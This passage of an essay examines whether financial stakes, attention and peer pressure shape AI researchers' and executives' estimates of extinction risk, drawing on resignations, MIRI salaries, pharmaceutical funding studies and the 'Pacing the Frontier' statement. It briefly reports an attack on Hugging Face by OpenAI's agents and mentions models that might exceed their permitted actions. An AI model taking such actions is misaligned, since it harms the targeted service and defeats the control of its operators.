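A critic could reply that holding back a model is also good publicity, because a product too dangerous to sell sounds impressive. That might be true of a model withheld for being too good at science, but it is less plausible for one that oversteps what it is allowed to do, since businesses would have to trust it with their files. If warnings, pauses and cancelled releases all count as marketing, the critic should say what a company could do that wouldn't count. One answer might be to give up a profitable model for good purely because of a forecast, before anything had gone wrong.

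People in the same company may also have different motives. A safety researcher may write a warning because she sincerely believes it, and the communications team may publish it as marketing because it makes the company look important.

### Promises attract attention too

If fear sells AI by making the technology seem powerful, hope should sell it at least as well. An investor who hears that AI could destroy the world has to work out why that makes it valuable, but one who hears that it will cure every disease doesn't. Altman has often voiced hope and fear together. In remarks that Weiss-Blatt collected, he called AI "potentially very good, potentially very terrible", and described the transition to superintelligence as perhaps the most important, hopeful and scary project in history.

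Attacking the pessimists can also bring attention. Newport's complaint about doom trolling appeared in the New York Times, online and in print. Daveshap became better known by warning about AI and now writes against people who give such warnings.

Attention may therefore reward any striking claim about AI, whether optimistic or pessimistic. A producer planning a television debate would probably invite one guest who expects extinction and another who expects the end of disease. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5%, and needs ten minutes to explain why it could be 1% or 20%, is less likely to be invited.

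## Does believing in AI doom cost more than it pays?

Most pessimists never become famous, and they have an obvious reply to the charge that they believe what suits them, which is that the belief makes their lives worse. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone lives with dread. She may turn down a well-paid job because of the belief, and people may laugh at her. We usually avoid beliefs that make us poorer and more miserable, so if she holds this one anyway, the evidence probably persuaded her.

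Some pessimists add that they wanted to reach the opposite conclusion. They love technology, and they think a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and perhaps save their families from dying of old age. One of them, who has spent years studying cognitive biases, describes a huge temptation to overrate the arguments for safety and finally say "let's build it!" This person admits that pessimists also have motives for their view, such as loyalty to the group and a wish to be proven right, but thinks motivated reasoning favors optimism on average.

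This version is stronger because it identifies the belief that pessimists would prefer. But it assumes they are choosing between a superintelligence that kills everyone and one that saves everyone. They could also conclude that AI will matter about as much as electricity, and so won't let anyone live for a thousand years. Someone who longs for superintelligence may find that more disappointing than a 40% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of paradise. Her hopes could lead her to overestimate how powerful AI will become, which would also raise her p(doom).

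### People who gave up money

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company. He was 75 and one of the most celebrated scientists in his field, so he probably gave up less by resigning than a young engineer would have. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested, so they could keep it.

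Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more. He joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024, after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time AI reaches human-level abilities. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen it and whom Willison quotes on his blog, reported that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, believing he would lose his. TIME puts his equity at about $2 million, and he estimated that it made up around 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take equity from people who hadn't signed.

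Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after four months. Employees have to stay for six months before any equity vests, so he left with none. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns equity in OpenAI, and if frightening claims make AI companies more valuable, as some critics believe, his warning could have made him richer. But he also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote either of them.

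These cases are good evidence that some people who warn about AI are sincere, but weaker evidence that people lose out just by holding the belief. Coxon lost his equity because he resigned, not because he feared AI. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still working at Anthropic. The losses come from acting on the belief, which believers can often choose not to do.

Outsiders also need to know what someone gave up by resigning. When Sharma, a safety lead at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that the world was in peril, a PC Gamer writer joked that maybe his stocks had just vested. Resigning can also bring rewards. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). There is no sign that he left for the attention, but someone who hoped to become a writer or campaigner might willingly give up some shares for it.

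### Pensions, children and distress

The evidence about private sacrifices is mostly anecdotal. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money aside for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Not saving will cost him a lot if he is wrong, but in the meantime he has more money to spend.

Most pessimists have good reasons to keep saving. Ruth, the safety researcher who puts the chance of extinction by 2040 at 40%, still thinks she will probably grow old. Spending everything could leave her poor for thirty years if the world survives, which is worse than having missed some holidays if it ends. So we can't conclude from her pension that she doesn't mean what she says. Emptying it would be stronger evidence of belief, but it would make sense only if she thought extinction was very likely or very close.

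It is also hard to learn much from people who say they won't have children because of AI. This would be an enormous sacrifice for someone who badly wanted children, but someone who was already unsure may just find AI an easier reason to give.

Some believers clearly suffer. One rationalist worried that the whole community might have a kind of group mental illness, rooted partly in sad childhood memories, but in calmer moments found that acknowledging AI risk felt healthier. If distress leads people to the belief, as Smith's theory suggests, then the distress isn't a harm caused by the belief.

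Another member of the community explained why a person might accept the unhappiness. Her work on AI safety may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the critical difference, but if it does, she might live for a million years. That is an expected gain of 100 years, which could outweigh decades of misery. The commenter doubted that many people make this calculation explicitly, but it shows how someone could be miserable because of a belief and still expect to gain a great deal from it.

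### What MIRI pays

The costly-belief argument is least convincing for people who warn about AI for a living. In January 2026, Effective Altruism Forum members discussed Barnett and colleagues' attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nick Laing wrote that he found it hard to trust people whose company exists to speed up AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same suspicion applies to their opponents. Bouchard wrote that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that both would very likely lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was extremely low.

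The figure for Yudkowsky is correct. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists his 2024 pay as $599,970, or $611,988 with benefits. The other staff it lists earned about $160,000 to $300,000 before benefits, which makes the figure for Soares plausible but doesn't confirm it.

MIRI paid Yudkowsky $103,120 in 2014 and $188,233 in 2022, then tripled his pay to $573,477 in 2023, according to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Civic Intelligence's compilation of tax data. By then he was already writing as if extinction were virtually certain, so the large salary can't explain how he came to believe it, though it could make the belief harder to give up. MIRI's chief executive earned only about $167,000 in 2023, according to Lucido's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

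Bouchard's claim that the funding would stop is harder to check. In 2024, MIRI received $595,907 in contributions, slightly less than it paid Yudkowsky. It spent $6.5 million, and its net assets fell from $19.7 million to $15.2 million. At that rate its reserves would last more than three years, so Yudkowsky wouldn't have lost his salary immediately if donors had left. But in the long run MIRI can't survive without donors who think the danger is serious.

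Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, thought a more moderate Yudkowsky might even attract more donations, because his views would be closer to the mainstream. Other nonprofits' finances give this some support. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. But the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI training, took in $21.3 million, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. A single large gift can distort one year's revenue, so we can't tell from these figures whether donors prefer moderate or extreme estimates. But the figures suggest that an organisation can raise a lot of money for work on AI risk without claiming that extinction is nearly certain.

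### What they could earn elsewhere

Kwa also argued that $235,000 isn't much money in the AI industry. He had earned nearly that much at MIRI as "basically an unproductive intern". He said OpenAI offers researchers who prepare for dangerous AI capabilities a starting salary of $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in equity, and METR pays senior researchers up to $450,000. So $600,000 seemed reasonable to him for someone with twenty years' experience.

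A member called David T drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Few organisations can pay an intern at a rate of more than $200,000 a year, and plenty of specialists at profitable companies earn less. He thought both sides of the AI debate had financial reasons to believe that AI is very important, and that people with equally strong views on malaria or factory farming missed out financially.

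Kwa and David T were answering different questions. To learn whether money pushes Soares toward pessimism rather than optimism, we should compare his salary with what an AI company would pay him. He was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI, and another commenter thought he could easily go back to industry and earn more. AI pessimism does pay well compared with an ordinary research job, which is the relevant comparison if we want to know whether money draws people toward the belief that AI will transform the world.

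People disagreed about what Yudkowsky would earn elsewhere. Bouchard thought he lacked the technical skills for even an entry-level research job at a leading AI company. Barnett guessed that he could make $600,000 a year outside AI risk if he searched "even moderately hard". Another member thought his and Soares's understanding of AI would be worth more than $1 million a year, and that their endorsement of a company's safety efforts could be worth billions, which someone else called close to nonsense.

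These guesses matter because the financial cost of a belief depends on what the person would otherwise earn. Yudkowsky's pessimism would earn him an extra $450,000 a year if his best alternative were a writing job at $150,000, but would cost him $400,000 a year if it were a job at $1 million.

Vasco Grilo, who had reposted the essay on the forum, added that money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. He assumed, as is common, that welfare rises with the logarithm of spending. Doubling someone's income for certain raises her welfare by about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), while a 1% chance of multiplying it by a hundred raises her expected welfare by only about 0.05. This weakens Kwa's point that Barnett, unlike Yudkowsky, will probably become a billionaire if his company succeeds. But a 10% chance of the same hundredfold increase raises expected welfare by about 0.46, which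 is a substantial incentive.

### A gift that was meant to leave Yudkowsky free

Michael Dickens believed a donor had requested Yudkowsky's high salary so that Yudkowsky could afford to say AI risk wasn't a big deal and shut MIRI down.

Yudkowsky gave a different account on 2 February, saying that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, which had risen in value and hadn't come through MIRI. As he understood it, the gift was partly meant to give him enough savings, after years of fairly low pay, to feel freer to say what he thought or change his mind. Dickens then added a correction to his comment. Because the gift was separate from Yudkowsky's salary, it doesn't explain why MIRI pays him so much.

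The gift was still a sensible way to reduce the pressure on Yudkowsky. With enough savings, he could lower his estimate without worrying about rent. But if MIRI closed as a result, he would still lose his salary, and a gift couldn't make up for losing his standing. Grilo pointed out that some circles see him as something of a prophet.

Yudkowsky also argued that, after changing MIRI's mission twice, he could probably change it a third time without losing his job. The first change did put his funding at risk, because he had to tell MIRI's main financial supporter, who had backed it to build AI quickly, that controlling AI might be a problem. But donors who feared AI had no reason to leave over the second change, and they might well leave if he announced that the danger was small.

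Bouchard objected that if money stopped mattering once a person had enough, we would have no reason to suspect Sam Altman, or an engineer who had already made $5 million. Another member, Nick K., replied that the donor had only wanted to weaken the incentive, and that nobody had claimed it would disappear.

### Barnett's account of his own incentives

Barnett called the claim that money influences Yudkowsky's views "very weak". He accepted that the charge was more plausible against himself, because he could profit far more from his beliefs than Yudkowsky could. But he had expressed scepticism about AI risk in hundreds of posts, messages and conversations since at least 2023. As far as he remembered, he had not intended to start an AI company until very shortly before he co-founded Mechanize.

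If he remembers correctly, the prospect of owning a company didn't produce his views. Bouchard noted similar evidence in favor of Yudkowsky, who believed in the danger long before that belief paid him well.

Barnett also argued that a selfish person in his position would have kept quiet, or started a company that branded itself as safety-focused while working on making AI more capable. He thought writing essays in favour of acceleration was a poor way to get rich. Nick K. replied that this defended Barnett only against the charge of deception, and that people may give up a lot to keep a coherent story about who they are.

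Barnett thinks people's peers influence their views on AI far more than money does. He compares this to billionaires who support higher taxes. One person's vote or opinion is very unlikely to change the tax rate, so a billionaire can favour a tax increase at almost no expense to herself. Barnett says the economist Bryan Caplan has discussed this logic. If the billionaire's friends also favour higher taxes, she may gain more from agreeing with them than she loses.

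This reasoning weakens the costly-belief argument too. Suppose Ruth owns shares in the AI company where she works. If she privately raises her estimate of the chance of AI doom from 5% to 40%, her shares are worth as much as before. If all her friends are worried about AI, she may even get on better with them. She loses money only if she resigns or sells.

Barnett's own career doesn't fit his theory neatly, because he engaged deeply with the AI safety community's arguments and ended up opposing it. But he and his two co-founders worked together at the research group Epoch before leaving to start Mechanize, so he had peers who agreed with him.

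### What we can learn from a sacrifice

A resignation like Coxon's can work as a costly signal, which is an act so expensive that people who don't hold the belief would seldom do it. Suppose that leaving an AI company means giving up shares worth $500,000. Ruth thinks the company may help kill everyone, and would pay up to $800,000 to stop taking part and be free to warn people. Her colleague Tom thinks the danger is tiny, but he would value the attention from a dramatic resignation at $200,000. By their own valuations, Ruth would gain $300,000 by leaving and Tom would lose $300,000, so only Ruth has reason to resign.

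The signal fails if the costs or rewards change enough. Tom will leave too if the shares are worth only $100,000, or if the attention is worth $600,000 to him because he plans to write a book. In either case, an observer could no longer tell from a resignation whether the person was worried about AI.

Suppose that Ruth is wrong and AI is harmless. She would still give up the $500,000, because her calculation depends only on what she believes. So once we know that she is sincere, the size of her sacrifice is no further evidence that AI is dangerous.

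Knowing that an informed person is sincere is still useful. Suppose that half of all AI researchers would be seriously worried if the danger were real, and a quarter if it weren't. If we start with a 10% estimate of the danger and learn that one researcher, chosen at random, is truly worried, the odds double from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and our estimate rises to about 18%. If we knew only that she said she was worried, she might be lying, so our estimate would rise by less. Her sacrifice can remove that doubt, but it can't raise our estimate above 18%. In practice our estimate should usually stay below that, because newspapers don't choose which researchers to quote at random.

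In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer may have been sincere, but the prediction was wrong.

A sacrifice may also be evidence of a belief other than AI doom. Kokotajlo risked his equity for the freedom to criticise OpenAI. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and distrusted her employer might have done what either of them did.

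Someone who is about to lose $2 million over a belief has a strong reason to check her arguments first, which could make the belief more accurate. But after she has given up the money, she has a reason not to check them, because finding a mistake would mean she gave it up for nothing.

### Sacrifices for false beliefs

Martyrs of rival religions have made much greater sacrifices, dying for doctrines that can't all be true. Charles Laughead's loss of his university job is good evidence that he believed in the flood Dorothy Martin predicted, but not that the flood would come.

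Some religious groups demand a lot of their members' time and money, and do well because of it. The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained in the 1990s that strict demands drive away people who want to enjoy the community without contributing to it. The members who remain get more committed company, so the demands are part of what makes belonging worthwhile. Something similar could happen among AI pessimists. A researcher who turns down a large salary from an AI company may earn the respect of the people whose opinion matters most to her, and we should weigh that respect against the lost salary.

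People also make sacrifices to protect their opinion of themselves, as Nick K. suggested. Imagine a company offers to double Ruth's salary if she stops working on safety and helps make its AI more capable. She has told everyone for years that such work could end the world, and she would feel like a fraud if she accepted. She refuses, giving up hundreds of thousands of dollars. Her refusal shows that she cares about being consistent, but she could have refused for that reason even if she had started to doubt her arguments.

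The costly-belief argument therefore works better for some pessimists than for others. An engineer with a lucrative job and few friends who worry about AI has little to gain from becoming alarmed, and she loses a lot if she gives up her equity. The argument is also more convincing for someone who adopted the belief twenty years ago, when it brought ridicule and little money, than for a student who adopts it today, when it brings friends and grants. A professional advocate may give up very little, because her contacts and reputation are worth most among people who share her fear. She could lose more by lowering her estimate of the risk than by keeping it, so lowering it would be better evidence of her honesty than any number of warnings.

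## What pushes AI builders and investors toward optimism?

A professional pessimist who announced that AI was safe might lose her salary. An engineer at an AI company who decided that AI was too dangerous to build could lose her job, a large shareholding and the belief that her work does good. Critics who look for motives behind pessimism should therefore also look for them behind optimism, where far more money is at stake.

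### What the builders own

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or $1.1 trillion without stock options and restricted stock, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Investing News Network's *Anthropic Starts Marketing Shares Ahead of IPO* (2026). Such valuations can fall quickly. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, went public in June at nearly $1.75 trillion, and its shares have since traded as much as 22% below the offer price.

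Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the company's IPO, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale would have brought them over $1.9 billion, although Investing News Network identifies the sellers only as "existing stockholders." Figures for ordinary employees are less complete. Thomas Kwa quoted a few for OpenAI, and *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mentions six- and seven-figure salaries there but gives no source.

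People who own AI shares lose money if governments slow AI down. *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that AI stocks fell that autumn partly because investors expected more oversight to complicate building data centres. Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* notes that Anthropic has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing capacity and will owe much of it even if demand falls short. If its executives became more worried and slowed down, the company would still have to pay those bills. But outside shareholders couldn't force them to speed up again, because the founders keep just over half of the votes.

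### How a stake could become a belief

Ruth's colleague Tom, who thinks the danger is tiny, owns $2 million of their company's shares. As Barnett's argument about billionaires implies, the shares don't reward him for his private opinion, but they would make it hard for him to change it. If he came to think that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone, he could resign and lose any unvested shares, or he could stay and see himself as a man who endangers his children for money. He would hate both, so he has a reason to examine the arguments for danger more harshly than the arguments for safety.

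His career gives him a similar reason, and it is harder to get rid of. Tom can sell his shares once they vest, but he has spent ten years learning to train very large models, and few employers outside the industry would pay him much for that skill.

He also spends his days with other people who build AI. He likes them, and if he called the work reckless, they would take it as an accusation. But they know a lot about AI, including which safety problems engineers have solved, so he may have become more optimistic because of what they taught him. An outsider can't easily tell which of his beliefs he learned from his colleagues and which he holds to stay on good terms with them.

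Investors have less of this daily contact, but a venture capitalist who has put her clients' money into AI would still have to explain herself if she decided it was dangerous. Selection probably matters too, since people who expect new technologies to turn out well are more likely to become venture capitalists.

Some motives are personal rather than financial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Someone with that history strongly wants AI to speed up medicine. The hope of cures is a good reason to build AI if engineers can make it safe, but it is also a motive to believe that they can.

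None of these motives requires a low p(doom). Tom only has to believe it is all right to keep building. He might believe this because he thinks the risk is tiny, because someone else would build the same thing anyway, or because he thinks his company is more careful than its rivals. There is some evidence about the size of the risk, but hardly any about the difference Tom's company makes to it, since nobody can see how AI would have developed without that company. Kunda found that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. So we should expect motivated reasoning to affect builders' beliefs about their own influence more than their p(doom), and someone who compares only p(doom) figures could miss it.

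### What happens when companies pay for research

The best evidence that funding shifts conclusions comes from medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most clinical trial reports disclose their funding, and that trials of similar drugs are often alike enough to compare. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

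Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 80 of every 100 company-sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

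The usual checks on a study's methods didn't explain the difference. Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got the treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, with a ratio of 0.83. Some of the bias may therefore enter when researchers interpret their results, although only six papers had looked at this.

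A more recent analysis, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, found a similar pattern. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Some of this may not be bias, because companies have good reason to pay for large trials of drugs they already expect to work. The funding was not random, so neither analysis can fully separate bias from good choices about what to test.

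An estimate of p(doom) is more like a review article than a drug trial, because an expert reads a mixed body of evidence and judges what it adds up to. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. Favourable results were thus 17.25 times as common among the industry-sponsored reviews, but with so few reviews the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 127.

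These findings suggest that honest professionals with a financial interest interpret evidence in its favour, and that inspecting their methods may not reveal the bias. The same is probably true of AI researchers. But we can't use a ratio for favourable drug studies to work out how many percentage points owning shares in an AI company takes off someone's p(doom). The Cochrane reviewers also learned very little about harms, which are what p(doom) concerns. They had only four papers on harms, and the results were compatible with sponsored studies reporting favourable findings anywhere from a third less often to nearly three times as often as other studies. Drug companies also seldom warn that their products could cause a catastrophe, whereas several AI companies have published alarming findings about their own models.

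### Technology companies and universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares how large technology companies fund academics with how tobacco companies once did. In 1954, after scientists linked smoking to lung cancer, the tobacco companies announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would cooperate with public health experts. They set up a council that paid for independent research. Much of that research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The council's money influenced which questions scientists studied, even when nobody told them what to conclude.

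Abdalla and Abdalla looked for financial ties between large technology companies and 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. When they also counted past jobs and funding for graduate study, 84% of those with known histories had some financial tie. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 32 of 33 had one.

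Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded, so their figures show only that funding could have biased those conclusions. They also say they can't prove the companies intended to influence anyone. The tobacco companies' intentions became known only because lawsuits exposed their internal documents. The "ethics" in Abdalla and Abdalla's study was mostly about fairness, and a professor might take Google's money and still worry about extinction.

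The same suspicion applies to critics of the industry. Abdalla and Abdalla mention that when one group criticised Google, the company questioned the group's work because it received money from Oracle, a competitor. Donors who fear AI also choose which questions to fund, and Coefficient Giving's grants could influence researchers' priorities as the tobacco council's money did.

### What we know about AI companies' own staff

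Researchers could test whether a stake in AI lowers p(doom) by asking the same question of AI company employees and equally knowledgeable people elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published a good comparison of this kind, a survey that asks investors and academics for the same estimate, or a study that follows people from before they join an AI company until after they leave.

The little evidence we have doesn't fit the simple explanation that financial interest makes people optimistic about AI. Hubinger and Nanda both work for AI companies and put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which is no lower than the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey. Some of the lowest estimates come from people with no obvious stake, such as the superforecasters in the adversarial collaboration. So shares in an AI company aren't necessary for a very low estimate and don't always prevent a high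 one. But we can't tell from these cases whether Hubinger would give a different estimate if he worked at a university.

A company's staff can also look more optimistic because worried employees leave. If 30 of a company's 100 researchers put the risk at 40% and the other 70 put it at 5%, the average is 15.5%. If ten of the worried researchers resign, the average falls to about 12.8%, although nobody has changed their mind. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. The safety researcher Joe Benton left about two weeks before Coxon and said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*.

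Anthropic's stock market debut gave researchers a chance to run a better test. They could have asked its staff for their p(doom) in October and again in December, after their shares had a public price. They would also have needed to ask people at OpenAI, which was still private, for comparison, because everyone in the industry heard the same news about AI between the two surveys.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on why people build

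Readers often ask Yudkowsky and Soares why anyone would build a machine that kills its builders. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they begin with the cynical answer that a researcher may think OpenAI will destroy the world with or without him, so he might as well take the salary. They think this explains some people but is overstated, and they offer several other explanations, which they describe as guesses.

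Yudkowsky and Soares think AI builders have got used to the danger. Structural engineers aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss chances of catastrophe at least ten thousand times higher. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to anaesthesia, where death rates stayed over a hundred times higher than today's for more than two decades, apparently because doctors had come to regard them as normal.

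They also blame ordinary overconfidence. Founders tend to overrate their chances, and people planning a large project tend to underrate its difficulties. The selection effect appears again among those who thought about superintelligence in 2015, since the ones who took the danger most seriously didn't start AI companies. If ten equally well-informed people estimate the risk at anything from 2% to 60%, the person who says 2% is the most likely to go ahead.

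Finally, they suspect that many builders don't believe their own warnings. They cite a founder who said, before he started a leading AI company, that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They think anyone who meant this would be horrified, and he didn't sound horrified to them. They think he wanted to seem visionary to friends who worried about AI and relaxed to everyone else.

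We should judge these explanations as strictly as Smith's theory that pessimists are addicted to fear, and they have some of the same weaknesses. It is hard to think of anything an executive could say while still running an AI company that wouldn't fit them. A low estimate is taken as overconfidence, an estimate of 20% as a sign of having got used to danger, and a high estimate given calmly as a failure to feel the danger. An executive's lack of horror is also poor evidence, because people get used to living with dreadful beliefs, as Ruth does when she makes dinner and pays into her pension.

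Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are all of clever people who harmed themselves or others, so we can't use them to estimate how often confident inventors are wrong. Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the statistician Ronald Fisher, who smoked and whose findings people used to defend cigarettes, died of colon cancer, which long-term smokers get 39% more often. If smoking causes all of that difference, the chance that it caused his cancer is about 28% (39 of every 139 cases among long-term smokers).

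The case of the anaesthetists is better evidence, because it documents a whole profession that accepted a needless risk for decades. The argument from overconfidence is also fairly strong, because psychologists have studied the planning fallacy in many settings unrelated to AI. But both are reasons to distrust anyone's confidence in a project they have never tried, and neither shows that money or status produced that confidence.

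Other pessimists suggest that people dismiss the danger because thinking about it is unbearable. This reverses Smith's theory, and a critic who could use both claims could attribute any estimate to fear. To avoid this, someone would have to predict which frightened people will exaggerate the danger and which will deny it.

### Leaders who state the risk and carry on

Some leaders of AI companies give substantial estimates of the danger, which suggests that owning such a company doesn't simply make people deny it. Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but he wrote this shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, so it doesn't show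 how he reasons with a company to protect.

These statements are easier to understand if the leaders need to believe that they should build. Musk said in June 2025 that he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots for fear of making "Terminator real", and then realised that it was happening whether he took part or not. He could use that argument to justify building at any level of risk. But it assumes that one more rich competitor changes nothing, when a new competitor could make everyone else hurry.

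Amodei (2026) relies on nearly the opposite premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thinks the danger depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll, so it matters a great deal who the developers are. Each man concludes that he should run an AI company, although Musk plays down his own influence and Amodei emphasises his.

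Either man could still be right. A careful company might discover safety methods that its rivals copy, and it might persuade governments to act. But it might also push those rivals to go faster, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Anthropic promises an "age of miracles" in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation*, but devotes 94 of the document's more than 300 pages to risk factors, including the risk that its models could act in ways that threaten humanity's existence. The warning is weak evidence of sincere concern, because companies that sell shares list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Investors still bought the shares, at a price above the range Anthropic first proposed.

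### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day, the statement had more than 1,200 signatures, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed it.

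The statement is good evidence against the idea that people who profit from AI can't see its dangers. It also shows roughly where the worried employees work. A GitHub user saved a copy of the list on the first day, and akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) counts 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic supplied nearly half of the names, although Google and Meta are much larger. If money alone determined people's views, we would expect fewer signatories from Anthropic, whose share value depends almost entirely on AI, than from Google or Meta, which also make a lot of money from advertising. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, although seeing that their chief executive had signed may also have influenced its staff.

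But signing required little sacrifice. Signers didn't have to stop work or give up shares. The statement was a request for tools that governments might use later, and thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that it wasn't a call for a slower pace now. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so its employees had little reason to fear that signing would anger him. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, and some may have expected trouble at work.

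Nor does a signature reveal a person's p(doom). One data scientist at Meta wrote that good outcomes were the most likely, but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. An Anthropic manager called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. An OpenAI employee wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. A Google employee feared that Google itself was making an existential catastrophe much more likely by contributing to the race. (All four were still working at the companies concerned.)

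A critic could say that the signatories chose the one remedy that requires no sacrifice from them, since a slowdown that binds everyone leaves each company's position intact. The signatories can reply that stopping alone wouldn't protect anyone from a rival's AI. Researchers could estimate how much self-interest contributes by asking the same employees whether they would support a six-month pause at their own company if no rival joined, and how much of their equity they would give up to get an international agreement.

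Coxon's signature is also useful because he signed while he was at Anthropic, before resigning in September. He therefore didn't become worried only after leaving, as someone who wanted to justify quitting might.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the statement and wrote that AI companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly, though he didn't ask them to stop training models. His reasons were AI's growing role in building new AI and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

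Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October alone, so a real delay could cost it a lot of money. If its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cared only about the share price, he would seem to have had good reason to keep quiet. In January, he had described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", according to Quartz.

How much the essay cost him is harder to say. Anthropic committed itself to only one of his three steps, which was to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. The other two need rival companies and foreign governments to cooperate. Altman and Musk endorsed the essay within a day, but Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow. Investors who expected no agreement,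 or expected one to bind every company equally, had little reason to mark the shares down. (Some critics would add that alarm is good marketing.)

An executive who offers to slow down only if his competitors do too may be sincere. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion if both race and $8 billion if both slow down, while a company that slows down alone earns $2 billion. An executive who cares only about money prefers that both race. One who would pay more than $2 billion for the extra safety prefers that both slow down, but he may still refuse to do it alone, because that would cost him $8 billion and reduce the danger much less. So the worried executive will call for an agreement and keep racing until he gets one. The one who cares only about money may also call for an agreement if he is confident that none will follow. We could tell them apart only when an agreement became achievable,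 by seeing whether they helped to reach it or found fault with the details.

### Which came first, the belief or the stake?

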